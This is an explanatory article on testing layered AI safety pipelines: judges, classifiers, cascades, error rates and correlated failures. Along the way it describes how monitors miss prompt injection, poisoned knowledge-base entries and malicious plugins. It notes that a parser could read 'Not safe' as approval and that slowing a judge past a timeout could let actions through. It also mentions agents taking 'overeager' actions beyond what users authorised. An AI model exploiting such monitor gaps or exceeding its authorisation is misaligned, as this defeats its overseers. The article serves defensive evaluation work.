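# Evaluating multi-agent safety pipelines: component tests, end-to-end tests and synthetic scenarios

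## What a layered safety pipeline is and what its tests measure

A safety pipeline is a sequence of components that together decide whether to allow, block, change or escalate something that an AI system receives, writes or does. Companies put such pipelines around chatbots and around agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. Each component has its own input and output. Some are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules, and others are language models with a prompt that specifies what to look for.

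In a multi-agent safety pipeline, several models or agents divide the checking between them. The system they protect may also consist of several agents. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) proposes input and output checks around a core of cooperating agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses several agents both to do the work and to check it. Its main agent can delegate work to subagents, and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a checking model reviews the handover when the main agent delegates the work and again when the subagent returns its results.

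### One request, step by step

An imaginary company has an office assistant, an AI agent that can read email and make bank transfers. An employee asks it to pay this month's invoice from the printer supplier. A fraudster has changed the account number on the invoice and added a line to tell any AI that reads it that the supplier has already confirmed the change.

The input screen, a small, fast model, first checks the request and the invoice for forbidden requests and for prompt injection, meaning text that someone plants in a document to redirect the agent reading it. The planted line is politely worded and the screen lets it pass. The agent then proposes a transfer of £4,200 to the new account. A judge, which is a language model that compares the action with the task, approves the transfer because the task was to pay the invoice. The permission check, a few lines of ordinary code, holds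 any transfer to an account that is not on the supplier list, so this one goes to the escalation agent. That agent gathers the earlier verdicts and can drop the action, send it back for another attempt or refer it to a person. Here it writes to the finance manager, who telephones the supplier and cancels the transfer. A log records each component's input and verdict, and the final outcome.

The pipeline's final outcome was correct in this case, but the input screen and the judge were both wrong, and only the log shows their errors.

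Published pipelines have similar parts in different orders. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes six layers, ordered from least to most computation. Simple rules catch obvious violations, later layers check for a supervisor's approval, and a language-model judge reviews only the cases that are still ambiguous. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the early layers pass only 3.1% of decisions to the judge. Such a judge receives a small and unusual part of the traffic, which matters when testing the judge alone.

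### Counting the errors

A pipeline misses when it lets a harmful case through and raises a false alarm when it stops a harmless one. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) report full counts of both errors in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. They placed Jev, a model that returns the probability that a text is harmful, in front of a small open-weight language model and blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. The test set held 720 prompts labeled harmful and 250 harmless ones, many of which only sound alarming, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo.

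| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 703 | 17 | 720 |
| Harmless prompts | 27 | 223 | 250 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the pipeline lets through, here 17 of 720, or 2.4%. Sensitivity is the share it catches, the other 703, or 97.6%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly blocks or escalates, 27 of 250, or 10.8%. Accuracy is the share of all cases with the right outcome, 703 harmful and 223 harmless cases out of 970, or 95.5%. AI developers often call the miss rate the false-negative rate, the false alarm rate the false-positive rate, and sensitivity recall. Medical writers prefer to report specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate.

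A prompt counts as "let through" if the language model answered it, whether or not the answer was harmful. One of the two researchers read 40 randomly chosen answers to harmful prompts from a run without the filter and found that six were safe, so the true rate of harm is probably somewhat lower than the miss rate.

Accuracy counts missed harmful prompts and false alarms together, so it doesn't show which error a pipeline makes. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a tiered version that blocked only the highest-scoring prompts outright. For middling scores, the model answered and Jev then checked the answer. This version let through 40 harmful prompts and stopped 10 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 94.8%, almost the same as before, although it missed more than twice as many harmful prompts and raised little more than a third as many false alarms. Accuracy also depends on the tester's mix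 of harmful and harmless cases, and few real services receive three harmful requests for every harmless one.

The extreme case is a test set with no harmless prompts. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026), by Rob Geada of the software company Red Hat, illustrates the problem with a two-line program that answers "BLOCK" to every prompt. On a set of only harmful prompts, its miss rate is zero and its accuracy is 100%, yet it would make any product useless. Adding harmless prompts reveals the flaw, because the program blocks all of them too, giving a false alarm rate of 100%. On the 970 prompts above, its accuracy would be 74%.

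Accuracy alone can make a filter that blocks everything look good, even on a test set that mixes attacks with harmless prompts. Geada tested a filter that searches for fixed patterns of text. It stopped 16.5% of the attacks and let 96.7% of the harmless prompts pass, for an accuracy of 51.1%. These figures imply that about 57% of the prompts were attacks, so a program that blocked every prompt would have been more accurate than the filter.

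### Two ways to combine layers

In any-layer blocking, the pipeline stops a case if at least one layer flags it. In a confirmation cascade, it stops a case only if a first layer flags it and a second layer confirms the flag. Medicine uses the same two rules to combine two diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists them as the OR rule, or "believe the positive", and the AND rule, or "believe the negative".

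Any-layer blocking reduces misses but increases false alarms, because a case gets through only if every layer passes it. The pipeline therefore misses no more harmful cases than the layer that misses the fewest, and raises at least as many false alarms as the layer that raises the most. A confirmation cascade, which blocks a case only if both layers flag it, has the opposite effect. It raises no more false alarms than the layer that raises fewer, and misses at least as many harmful cases as the layer that misses more. These limits hold however the layers' errors are related, provided each layer would return the same verdict on the same case in either arrangement.

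The table above is an instance of any-layer blocking, because the language model behind the filter can refuse a prompt too. The filter by itself let 22 harmful prompts through; the model refused five of them, which leaves 17. The filter wrongly blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model turned down another three, which makes 27. (One of those three was in fact an answer, to a question about pineapples joining political parties, that the scoring program mistook for a refusal.)

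Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user, uses a two-stage cascade. A fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, returns yes or no. Only if it flags an action does a second stage review the same material and reason about it at length. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of them, and the full cascade 0.4%. But on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate because constant interruptions drive users to switch the checks off.

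The better arrangement depends on which error does more harm. Ohio State University's *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel*, a teaching page for veterinarians, recommends the OR rule when missing a disease has serious consequences. Many pipelines combine the two arrangements. In the invoice example, the input screen, the judge and the permission check use any-layer blocking, but the last step becomes a cascade if the escalation agent may release what they stopped. *ElephantBroker* prevents one automatic layer from releasing what another has stopped by always taking the stricter of two verdicts. Fanshawe and colleagues list a further rule, "believe the extreme", which uses a second test only when the first is indeterminate. The tiered version of the Jev filter works this way.

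### Why builders add layers

Every layer takes time and money, and under any-layer blocking it adds false alarms of its own. The argument for accepting these drawbacks comes from older dangerous industries, above all nuclear power, where engineers call layered protection defence in depth. *Defence in Depth*, a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes "layers of overlapping provisions" that make up for a failure before it harms anyone. *Human error* (2000), by the psychologist James Reason, contains the image that most people now associate with the idea. It compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

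The argument assumes that the layers fail in different cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this assumption matters. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they all fail in exactly the same cases, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai are writing about methods for making AI systems safe in the first place, but the same arithmetic applies to the layers of a pipeline.

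The Swiss cheese model can make the assumption look safer than it is. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random and aligning by chance. But according to Reason's own article, bad design decisions leave long-lasting holes, and mishaps tend to recur in patterns. An attacker who can try many wordings isn't relying on chance either, and two judges that run on the same language model may well overlook the same things.

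A new layer contributes only the harmful cases that it catches and the other layers miss, and there can be very few of these. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom encountered one plainly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers refused 143 of these commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Of the 116 that auto mode let through, the testers had refused six, so requiring human approval as well would have cut the misses only from 116 to 110. The testers were not working on their own code, and people might check more carefully when they have something to lose. Even so, an evaluation has to measure the miss rate of human approval, as it does for any other component.

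### Component, integration and end-to-end tests

A component test examines one component with the rest of the pipeline absent or replaced by fixed inputs. To test the judge in the invoice example, a tester might write 200 cases, each pairing a task with a proposed action, and compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers. An end-to-end test runs the assembled pipeline and scores the final outcome, which in this example is whether the money left the account. An integration test falls between the two and checks whether neighbouring components work together.

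Tests of individual components can miss faults in how the components connect. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, the judge must begin its reply with SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE. A short program takes whichever of these words appears first in the reply's first line, ignoring capitalization, and SAFE lets the action proceed. If the judge broke the format and wrote "Not safe", the program would match "safe" and allow the action. Both could still pass separate tests, because the judge's verdict would be correct and the program would have followed its rule.

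The distinction comes from software engineering, where programmers traditionally built small units, joined them and then checked the finished product, testing at each stage. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the introductory syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, still separates component testing, component integration testing and system testing, and includes end-to-end tasks in system testing.

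Testing one module at a time makes errors much easier to repair, because any error found must lie in that module (Myers, 2012, *The Art of Software Testing*). *Larger Testing*, Graves's account of practice at Google, compares a unit test to a physics problem set in a vacuum, since it is fast and reliable but misses problems caused by the surrounding system. Larger tests are closer to real use, but they are slower, less stable and harder to assign to an owner when they break. A Microsoft training course illustrates how component and end-to-end results can differ, using an invented shop that runs 14 agents. The three agents whose scores it gives pass their own tests with scores of 92% to 97%, yet 18% of complex customer requests end in a confused or wrong result. These figures are not evidence about real systems, but the failure they describe is plausible: one agent quotes a refund without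 accounting for a shipping charge that another has just added.

Anyone who runs or judges such an evaluation therefore needs to answer three questions, and Anthropic's figures for auto mode give an example of each.

- What does each kind of test show? The 8.5% false alarm rate describes the first stage alone and the 0.4% describes the cascade, and a reader who mixes them up will be wrong by a factor of twenty.
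- What conclusions can invented scenarios support? The same cascade missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, against 17% of the real overeager actions, and the two sets differ in the kind of harm as well as in their origin.
- How far can anyone trust a figure that rests on few cases? That 17% is about nine actions out of 52, and a single further miss would have raised it by two percentage points.

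## Testing each component on its own

Before testing a component, the tester writes down what it must do and what it may assume about its input, because otherwise nobody can tell which of its outputs are wrong. The judge in the invoice example receives a task and a proposed action, and must reject any action that the task doesn't call for. It may assume that the task comes from the employee, but not that the invoice is honest, because the input screen lets some attacks through.

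A component's specification can be short. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) tests judges that only decide whether a tool call, a command that an agent sends to one of its tools, is consistent with the task. The judge must write ALLOW or BLOCK on the first line, followed by a one-sentence reason.

A specification also keeps a tester from faulting a component for missing something it was not designed to detect. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a small safety model from Meta, on thousands of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. It flagged essentially none of them. The model sorts text into 14 categories of harmful content, and a request to ignore earlier instructions fits none of these, so "safe" was the correct answer under its specification. A pipeline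 that relied on it to stop jailbreaks would still be unprotected against them.

### Unit tests and labeled sets

Fixed rules always give the same output for the same input, so a single wrong answer proves there is a bug. Testers can check them with unit tests, each of which supplies one input and expects one exact output. For the permission check in the invoice example, a tester would confirm that the check passes a transfer to a listed account and holds one if a digit of the account number differs. Other tests would try an account number with spaces, a listed account that belongs to a different supplier, and an empty supplier list. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends unit tests for an agent's tools, memory and knowledge base. Its examples include empty queries, very long queries, special characters, and one user trying to read another's stored data.

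Language models don't fit this scheme, because their output varies and even a good one makes some mistakes. Testing them requires a labeled set, a collection of cases with the right answer attached to each, and produces a miss rate and a false alarm rate.

Those rates depend on accurate labels. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, checked theirs by drawing 200 prompts from a set of 1,472 that were supposed to be harmless. One of the two researchers confirmed that 197 were. A second person, who saw neither the earlier labels nor any detector's verdicts, agreed on 199 of the 200 judgments. If about 1.5% of the "harmless" prompts are doubtful, they hardly affect a false alarm rate of 30%, but they could account for all of a 1% rate.

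Many components contain both a model and ordinary code. A judge, for example, usually has code that builds its prompt and code that reads its reply. The tester can unit-test the code, evaluate the model on a labeled set, and then run the labeled set through the two together.

### Harmless cases that look harmful

Most harmless requests look nothing like an attack, so almost any detector will let them through. Harmless requests that share words or topics with attacks are more informative tests. In the invoice example, a supplier might write "please ignore our previous invoice" or announce a real change of bank.

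Detectors often fail on such cases because they have learned to react to particular words. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes defenses that refused one passage of software documentation because it explained how "to ignore whitespace differences" and another because it told the reader to "override" a default setting. One defense, StruQ, refused about 70% of the harmless samples with such trigger words, whatever their subject. Another, SecAlign, refused at most 6.7% of the samples on general subjects but 45% to 65% of the samples that also used security vocabulary. A test set without security texts would have greatly understated how often SecAlign refuses harmless text.

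A guard model's false positive rate can also depend on the number of trigger words in a prompt. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

A popular summary score can hide all this. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful:

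F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is perfect. The Jev pipeline from the previous section has a sensitivity of 97.6% and a positive predictive value of 96.3%, so its F1 is 0.97, even though it stopped more than a tenth of the harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim found a wider gap in a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test prompts but blocked about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts they took from public collections. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so a third is not an estimate of the false alarm rate in real use. Adjusting the detectors did not remove this weakness. None of the three types they trained reached an F1 of 0.95 at any setting while keeping false alarms on these prompts to 10% or less.

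Adding harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same style, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. The suspicious-looking harmless examples in a test should therefore come from a different source than those in the training data.

F1 is nearly meaningless when a test set contains few harmless cases. One of the sets that Majhi and colleagues used has 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts. PromptGuard, another small model from Meta, flagged all 100 harmless prompts and still had an F1 of 0.984. The simplest protection is to report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, and to list the false alarm rate on hard harmless cases on its own line.

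### Choosing the threshold

Some components return a score, and the pipeline blocks a case if the score reaches a threshold. The tester should choose the threshold on one labeled set, the validation set, and measure the error rates on another, the test set. The threshold that does best on the validation set does so partly because it happens to fall on the right side of a few borderline cases, so error rates measured on that set would tend to be too low.

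Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 on 3,989 validation prompts, chose the one with the highest F1, and used it unchanged on all their test sets. They trained each detector five times from different random starting points. For one detector, the best thresholds from the five runs were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. A team that retrains a model therefore has to choose the threshold again, even if the training data and method stay the same.

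A team that considers misses worse than false alarms may not want the threshold with the highest F1. It can instead set a maximum miss rate and, among the thresholds that stay within it, choose the one with the fewest false alarms.

The validation and test sets must also not share prompts that differ only slightly in wording, because the test would then partly repeat the validation. Shire and Kim prevented this by putting every rewording of a prompt into the same set as the original.

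### Repeating the runs

A judge can return different verdicts on the same case, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely word. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another. The remaining changes probably come from how providers run their models, for example from small rounding differences when a computer processes several requests together.

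Safety judges vary in the same way. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five judges assess the same records of agent behavior three times each at temperature 0, then compared the verdicts in pairs. Between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs disagreed, depending on the judge. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, was among the less stable, at 6.3%. The share of cases with inconsistent verdicts is higher, because when one verdict out of three differs, two of the three pairs disagree. A rate of 6.8% of pairs therefore corresponds to about 10% of cases.

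A judge's overall results vary less between runs than its verdicts on single cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten runs of a judge comparing two models' answers to 50 prompts. The judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs on only 40 of the prompts, yet the same model won overall in every run. A tester can therefore put some trust in an error rate from a few runs, but if a single verdict flips after a change to the prompt, that is not evidence that the change caused it. Three runs may be enough to measure the variation. When Weng and colleagues increased their runs from three to six, the rate of disagreement changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

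If the live pipeline calls the judge once per case, the tester should average the error rates of the repeated runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs would measure a different and probably better component.

A judge model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 15 judge models on two sets of paired answers. On one set, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, but it also changed its verdict most often when the two answers swapped places, in 18.9% of cases.

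The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. Weng and colleagues rewrote a safety policy in ways that three human readers all agreed preserved its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the original did. GPT-5.6-sol showed no such extra flips, so this weakness may fade as judges improve. A team that hasn't checked its own judge for this weakness should treat the prompt as part of the component and repeat the test after every edit, including edits that only tidy the text.

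### Timeouts, malformed input and unreadable verdicts

The specification has to state whether the pipeline blocks the case, allows it, tries again or escalates it when a component gives no usable answer. Testers can provoke these failures with a test double, a simple program that stands in for the real model. A double can be written to never reply, or to return an empty message, half a message or a verdict in the wrong format. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists reusable test doubles and ways to replay recorded runs among the tools that agent developers still lack.

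A program in *SafeHarness* reads the reply "Not safe" as SAFE. A tester could catch this fault without running the rest of the pipeline by using a test double that returns "Not safe". The program would fail the test if the specification added that any reply outside the agreed format counts as UNSAFE.

Timeouts are worth testing with realistic limits, because slow replies can be common enough to matter even when the typical reply is fast. The cloud-based judge in Ge's study, GPT-4o-mini, answered half of the English cases within 1.13 seconds, but one case in a hundred took more than 3.67 seconds. With a three-second limit, the pipeline would get no verdict in at least one case in a hundred. If it let those cases through, an attacker might try to slow the judge down.

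Unreadable verdicts can change a test result more than the judge's actual mistakes do. Weng and colleagues requested verdicts in JSON and allowed two retries, but Gemini 3 Flash still often returned output their program couldn't read. Among the readable verdicts, rewording the policy flipped 7.6% more than rerunning it unchanged did. Counting every unreadable verdict as a flip raises the figure to 26.6%. Weng and colleagues recommend that every report on a judge state how the tester read the verdicts, how many retries the judge had and how many times each case ran.

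The natural way to count an unreadable verdict is by what the live pipeline would do with the case. It is a miss if the pipeline would let a harmful case through, and a false alarm if it would block a harmless one. Dropping these cases from the test makes the component look better than it is.

### Ideal inputs and forwarded inputs

Every component after the first depends on what the earlier ones pass on. A tester can measure how well a component does its own job by giving it ideal inputs, which are the correct output of the earlier components. The tester can also measure how well it does that job in this particular pipeline by giving it forwarded inputs, which are whatever the real earlier components produced, including their mistakes.

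A system for assessing crop damage, though unrelated to AI safety, shows how far apart the two results can be. Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) describe it in *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*. They designed it for insurance schemes that pay farmers based on photographs, and tested it on phone pictures of maize from small farms in Kenya. A screening model estimates the probability that the crop is damaged. If the probability is at least 0.5, the picture goes to a diagnosis model, which can answer "drought" or "weeds" but not "healthy".

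The diagnosis model scored an F1 of 0.932 on ideal inputs, the 2,616 test pictures that really showed damage. The whole system scored 0.767 when the screening model decided which pictures to forward. The screening model's decisions account for the difference.

| | Forwarded to the diagnosis model | Declared healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged crops | 2,558 | 58 | 2,616 |
| Healthy crops | 526 | 429 | 955 |

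The screening model forwarded 526 of the 955 healthy crops, or 55%, and the diagnosis model could only label each of them as drought or weeds. On the damaged crops that reached it, the diagnosis model did as well as before.

The two scores are not directly comparable. The 0.932 averages two answers, drought and weeds, on damaged crops only, while the 0.767 averages three answers, including "healthy", on all the pictures. A fairer baseline is the score the system would get with a perfect screening model. Healthy crops would then score 1, and the diagnosis model would keep its scores of 0.893 for drought and 0.971 for weeds, for an average of about 0.955. The screening model's errors therefore lower the system's score by almost 0.19, slightly more than the 0.165 difference between the two published scores.

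Improving the diagnosis model could recover very little of that. Raising the screening threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 helped much more. It cut the number of healthy crops forwarded from 526 to 293 and raised the whole system's score to 0.821. But it also increased the number of damaged crops the system missed from 58 to 178, which broke the designers' rule that the system must catch at least 95% of them. The diagnosis model's score on ideal inputs stayed at 0.932 throughout, because that test doesn't involve the screening model.

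An early component can also forward too little. Majhi and colleagues built a pipeline that runs a pattern filter, then a lightweight classifier, then a small neural network. The classifier forwards only the prompts it classifies with low confidence. On attacks from sources absent from the classifier's training data, the neural network alone missed 2.5%, while the whole pipeline missed 60%. The classifier labeled most of these attacks harmless with high confidence, so only a fifth of the prompts reached the neural network.

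Testing the neural network on forwarded inputs would not have exposed this problem, because the earlier component never forwarded the missing attacks. Evaluators who record forwarded inputs should also record the inputs that the earlier component held back, and count how many of those were harmful.

Ideal inputs can be too clean as well as too well sorted. When Hagbe and colleagues made the diagnosis model's pictures noisy, as a poor camera would, the model's F1 fell from 0.932 to 0.745. A judge might likewise do well on tidy task descriptions but badly on the long, partly garbled ones a real agent passes to it.

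Most components need both tests. Ideal inputs are better while a team is still improving the component, because changes elsewhere in the pipeline don't affect the results. With forwarded inputs, the team has to record and label them again after every such change. Labeling them sometimes reveals a flaw in the specification. For example, neither of the diagnosis model's two options is correct for a healthy crop, which is a good reason to add a third.

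### Five judges in a four-layer pipeline

Ge's study, from March 2026, applies much of this procedure to a pipeline for agents that use tools. The pipeline has four layers:

- a sandbox, which isolates the programs that the agent runs from the rest of the computer
- a judge, which compares each tool call with the task
- signed permission tokens, which limit what agents may ask of each other
- an audit log, which nobody can alter afterwards

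Ge tested the judge on 1,081 tool calls generated with a language model, both in Chinese and in a machine translation into English. Of these, 504 were harmless, and 457 belonged to the two main classes of attack: prompt injection and planting false entries in a knowledge base that the agent consults. The other 120 came from malicious plugins, which are add-ons that do more than they declare. The judges received each task and tool call as fixed text, so the test didn't require an attack to succeed against a real agent first.

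Five language models acted as the judge. The table shows their results on the 457 main attacks and 464 of the harmless calls. It excludes 40 harmless plugin calls used as a separate control.

| Judge | Attacks intercepted, Chinese | Attacks intercepted, English | False alarms, Chinese | False alarms, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2% | 98.5% | 9.7% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 97.8% | 37.5% | 37.7% |
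| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% | 95.0% | 34.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.8% | 94.3% | 27.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 95.4% | 3.2% | 12.3% |

Interception rates range only from 93.0% to 98.5%, while false alarm rates range from 3.2% to 37.7%. On the Chinese set, ranking the models by false alarms nearly reverses their order on interception. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest interception rate but also the lowest false alarm rate, while Llama-3.1-8B has the second-highest interception rate and the highest false alarm rate.

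Llama-3.1-8B missed 9 of the 457 attacks and GPT-4o-mini missed 32, but Llama-3.1-8B also blocked 174 of the 464 harmless calls, against 15 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3.1-8B therefore stopped 23 more attacks but raised 159 more false alarms, on a test set where about half the calls are attacks. Attacks are far rarer in ordinary use, so it would raise many more false alarms there for each extra attack it stopped. Qwen2.5-14B is a serious candidate because it has the highest interception rate and a fairly low false alarm rate on the Chinese set.

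The same problem is worse with malicious plugins. On the Chinese set, Llama-3.1-8B intercepted 99.2% of them and Qwen2.5-14B intercepted 77.5%. But Llama-3.1-8B also blocked 35 of the 40 harmless plugin calls, while Qwen2.5-14B blocked none. BART-MNLI, an older kind of language classifier, intercepted all 120 malicious plugins by blocking every plugin call. Without the 40 harmless plugin calls, this would have gone unnoticed, because BART-MNLI raised no false alarms on the other harmless calls and caught less than a tenth of the main attacks.

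Plugins are hard for these judges to assess because the specification only requires them to check whether a call is consistent with the user's task. A malicious plugin might summarize a document, as the user wanted, and also send a copy to an outside address. That call is still partly consistent with the task.

The average also hides differences between kinds of plugin attack. On the Chinese set, GPT-4o-mini caught 90% of the plugins that tried to gain extra privileges but only 47% of those that tried to install themselves permanently. Each kind has just 30 cases, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is large enough to justify reporting each kind separately.

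Ge responds to the weak results on plugins by arguing that the sandbox and the permission tokens should catch what the judge misses, but the study doesn't test whether they do. It measures error rates only for the judge. For the other three layers, it reports only how long they take: about 1 millisecond to start the sandbox, less than 0.02 to check a token and about 4 to write to the log. These layers mostly apply fixed rules, so unit tests would suit them. A tester could present an expired token, a token issued to a different agent and a message altered after signing, run a program in the sandbox that tries to read a forbidden file, and try to delete a line from the log.

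### What component tests do well and what they miss

Component tests are quick enough to run on many cases. GPT-4o-mini takes about a second per verdict, so the 921 calls behind its figures in one language take roughly 15 minutes. Component tests also make errors easy to locate, as Myers pointed out, though with a labeled set the label may be wrong rather than the component.

Because a component test uses few resources, it is also practical to repeat it in full after each change. Ge shortened the maximum length of Qwen3.5-9B's replies to save time and ran the 921 Chinese cases again. The typical response time fell from 2 seconds to 0.3, and the interception rate barely changed, from 96.5% to 96.3%. The false alarm rate fell from 34.1% to 29.3%, a side effect that would have been easy to miss in a handful of end-to-end runs. Another run at the old setting would help separate the effect of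 the change from ordinary variation.

A component test does not measure what happens after the component gives its verdict. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if the detector passes it, whether or not the model behind the detector would obey it. In a full pipeline, a later layer may stop an attack that the detector missed, and an escalation agent may release a harmless case that the detector stopped. A component's errors can therefore cause less harm than its error rates suggest. They can also cause more harm, if one wrong verdict leads later components to make errors.

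Tests on single inputs also leave out attacks that unfold over time. An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages, each harmless on its own. A detector that checks one message at a time may pass them all, and if the labeled set consists of single messages, each pass will count as correct.

Faults that fall outside every component's specification are the hardest to find this way. Suppose the printer supplier in the invoice example inflates its bill from £4,200 to £42,000. The company pays ten times what it owes, even though each component meets its specification. The input screen finds no planted instructions, the judge confirms that the payment matches the task, and the permission check finds the account on its list.

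## What component scores imply for the whole pipeline

Component tests produce a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each layer. These rates limit how high or low the whole pipeline's error rates can be, but the actual values depend on how often the layers are wrong about the same cases.

### The product rule and its limits

Suppose a pipeline uses any-layer blocking with three layers, each of which misses 10% of harmful cases, and a tester runs 1,000 harmful cases through it. The first layer misses 100 of them. If the layers' errors are independent, a miss by one layer gives no information about whether another will miss the same case. The second layer then misses a tenth of those 100, and the third misses a tenth of the remaining 10. One case gets through, for a joint miss rate of 0.1%. For k independent layers with miss rates m₁ to mₖ, the rule is:

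joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × ... × mₖ

But the three layers would have the same scores if they all missed the same 100 cases, and then 10% of the harmful cases would get through. They would also have the same scores if no single case defeated all three, and then nothing would get through. Without an assumption about how the errors are related, the scores establish only this:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ + ... + mₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ the smallest single miss rate

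The lower limit on the share of harmful cases that get through holds because the layers together can't catch more cases than the sum of what each catches alone. This limit is above zero only when the layers' individual catch rates add up to less than 100%. For example, two layers that each miss 60% of harmful cases catch at most 80% between them, so at least 20% get through.

The false alarm rate under any-layer blocking is much easier to predict than the joint miss rate. Three layers that each stop 2% of harmless cases will together stop between 2%, if they all flag the same cases, and 6%, if their false alarms never overlap. Independent layers would stop 5.9%. Adding the false alarm rates therefore overestimates the total by a factor of three at most, whereas multiplying the three 10% miss rates could underestimate the joint miss rate by a factor of 100.

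A confirmation cascade stops a case only if both layers flag it, so the product rule applies to false alarms instead of misses. If each layer wrongly flags 2% of harmless cases, the cascade's false alarm rate would be 0.04% if the layers were independent, but it could be as high as 2% if they aren't. The cascade misses a harmful case if either layer misses it, so two layers that each miss 10% will together miss between 10% and 20%.

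Some designers use the product rule to argue for more layers. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots and describes the chance that an attack passes all of them as the product of the layers' failure probabilities. The attack's chance of success would then fall exponentially as layers are added. Elsewhere, the paper allows for correlated failures, but whether that allowance is large enough has to be measured.

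### Four published cascades

Ge's study of five judges also includes confirmation cascades, which can be used to check the product rule against data. Each cascade has Qwen3.5-9B as the first layer and one of the other four judges as the second. Ge calculated the cascades' error rates by combining the verdicts the judges had already given on the same calls.

The table shows false alarm rates. The predicted rates are the two judges' published rates multiplied together, following the product rule, and are not from Ge's study.

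| Second judge | Language | First judge alone | Second judge alone | Cascade, predicted | Cascade, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Chinese | 34.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | English | 23.7% | 12.3% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chinese | 34.1% | 9.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | English | 23.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 9.7% |

The measured rates are between 1.7 and 2.3 times the predicted ones because the judges' errors are not independent. In the second row, for example, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly flagged 110 of the 464 harmless English calls. If GPT-4o-mini's errors were independent of these, it would have flagged about 12.3% of the 110, or 13 or 14 calls. It flagged 31 (28%), about four times its rate on the other 354 harmless calls, of which it flagged 26 (7%).

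The first row is weak evidence by itself because it compares nine false alarms with an expected five. The four rows also aren't independent experiments, since they share a first judge and the English calls are translations of the Chinese ones. Still, all four differ from the prediction in the same direction, three by a wide margin. The cascades are still useful, since adding Qwen3.5-9B in front of GPT-4o-mini nearly halved its false alarms on the English set.

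The judges also miss some of the same attacks. On the Chinese set, Qwen3.5-9B missed 16 of the 457 main attacks and GPT-4o-mini missed 32. The cascade missed 37, which is every attack that at least one judge missed, so both judges must have missed the same 11 (16 + 32 − 37). If their misses were independent, they would have had about one in common.

This overlap lowers a confirmation cascade's miss rate, because an attack that both judges miss counts as one miss instead of two. The cascade missed 8.1% of the attacks, while the product rule predicts 10.3%. Under any-layer blocking, the same overlap would raise the miss rate, and the two judges would let through 2.4% of the attacks instead of the 0.2% that the product rule predicts.

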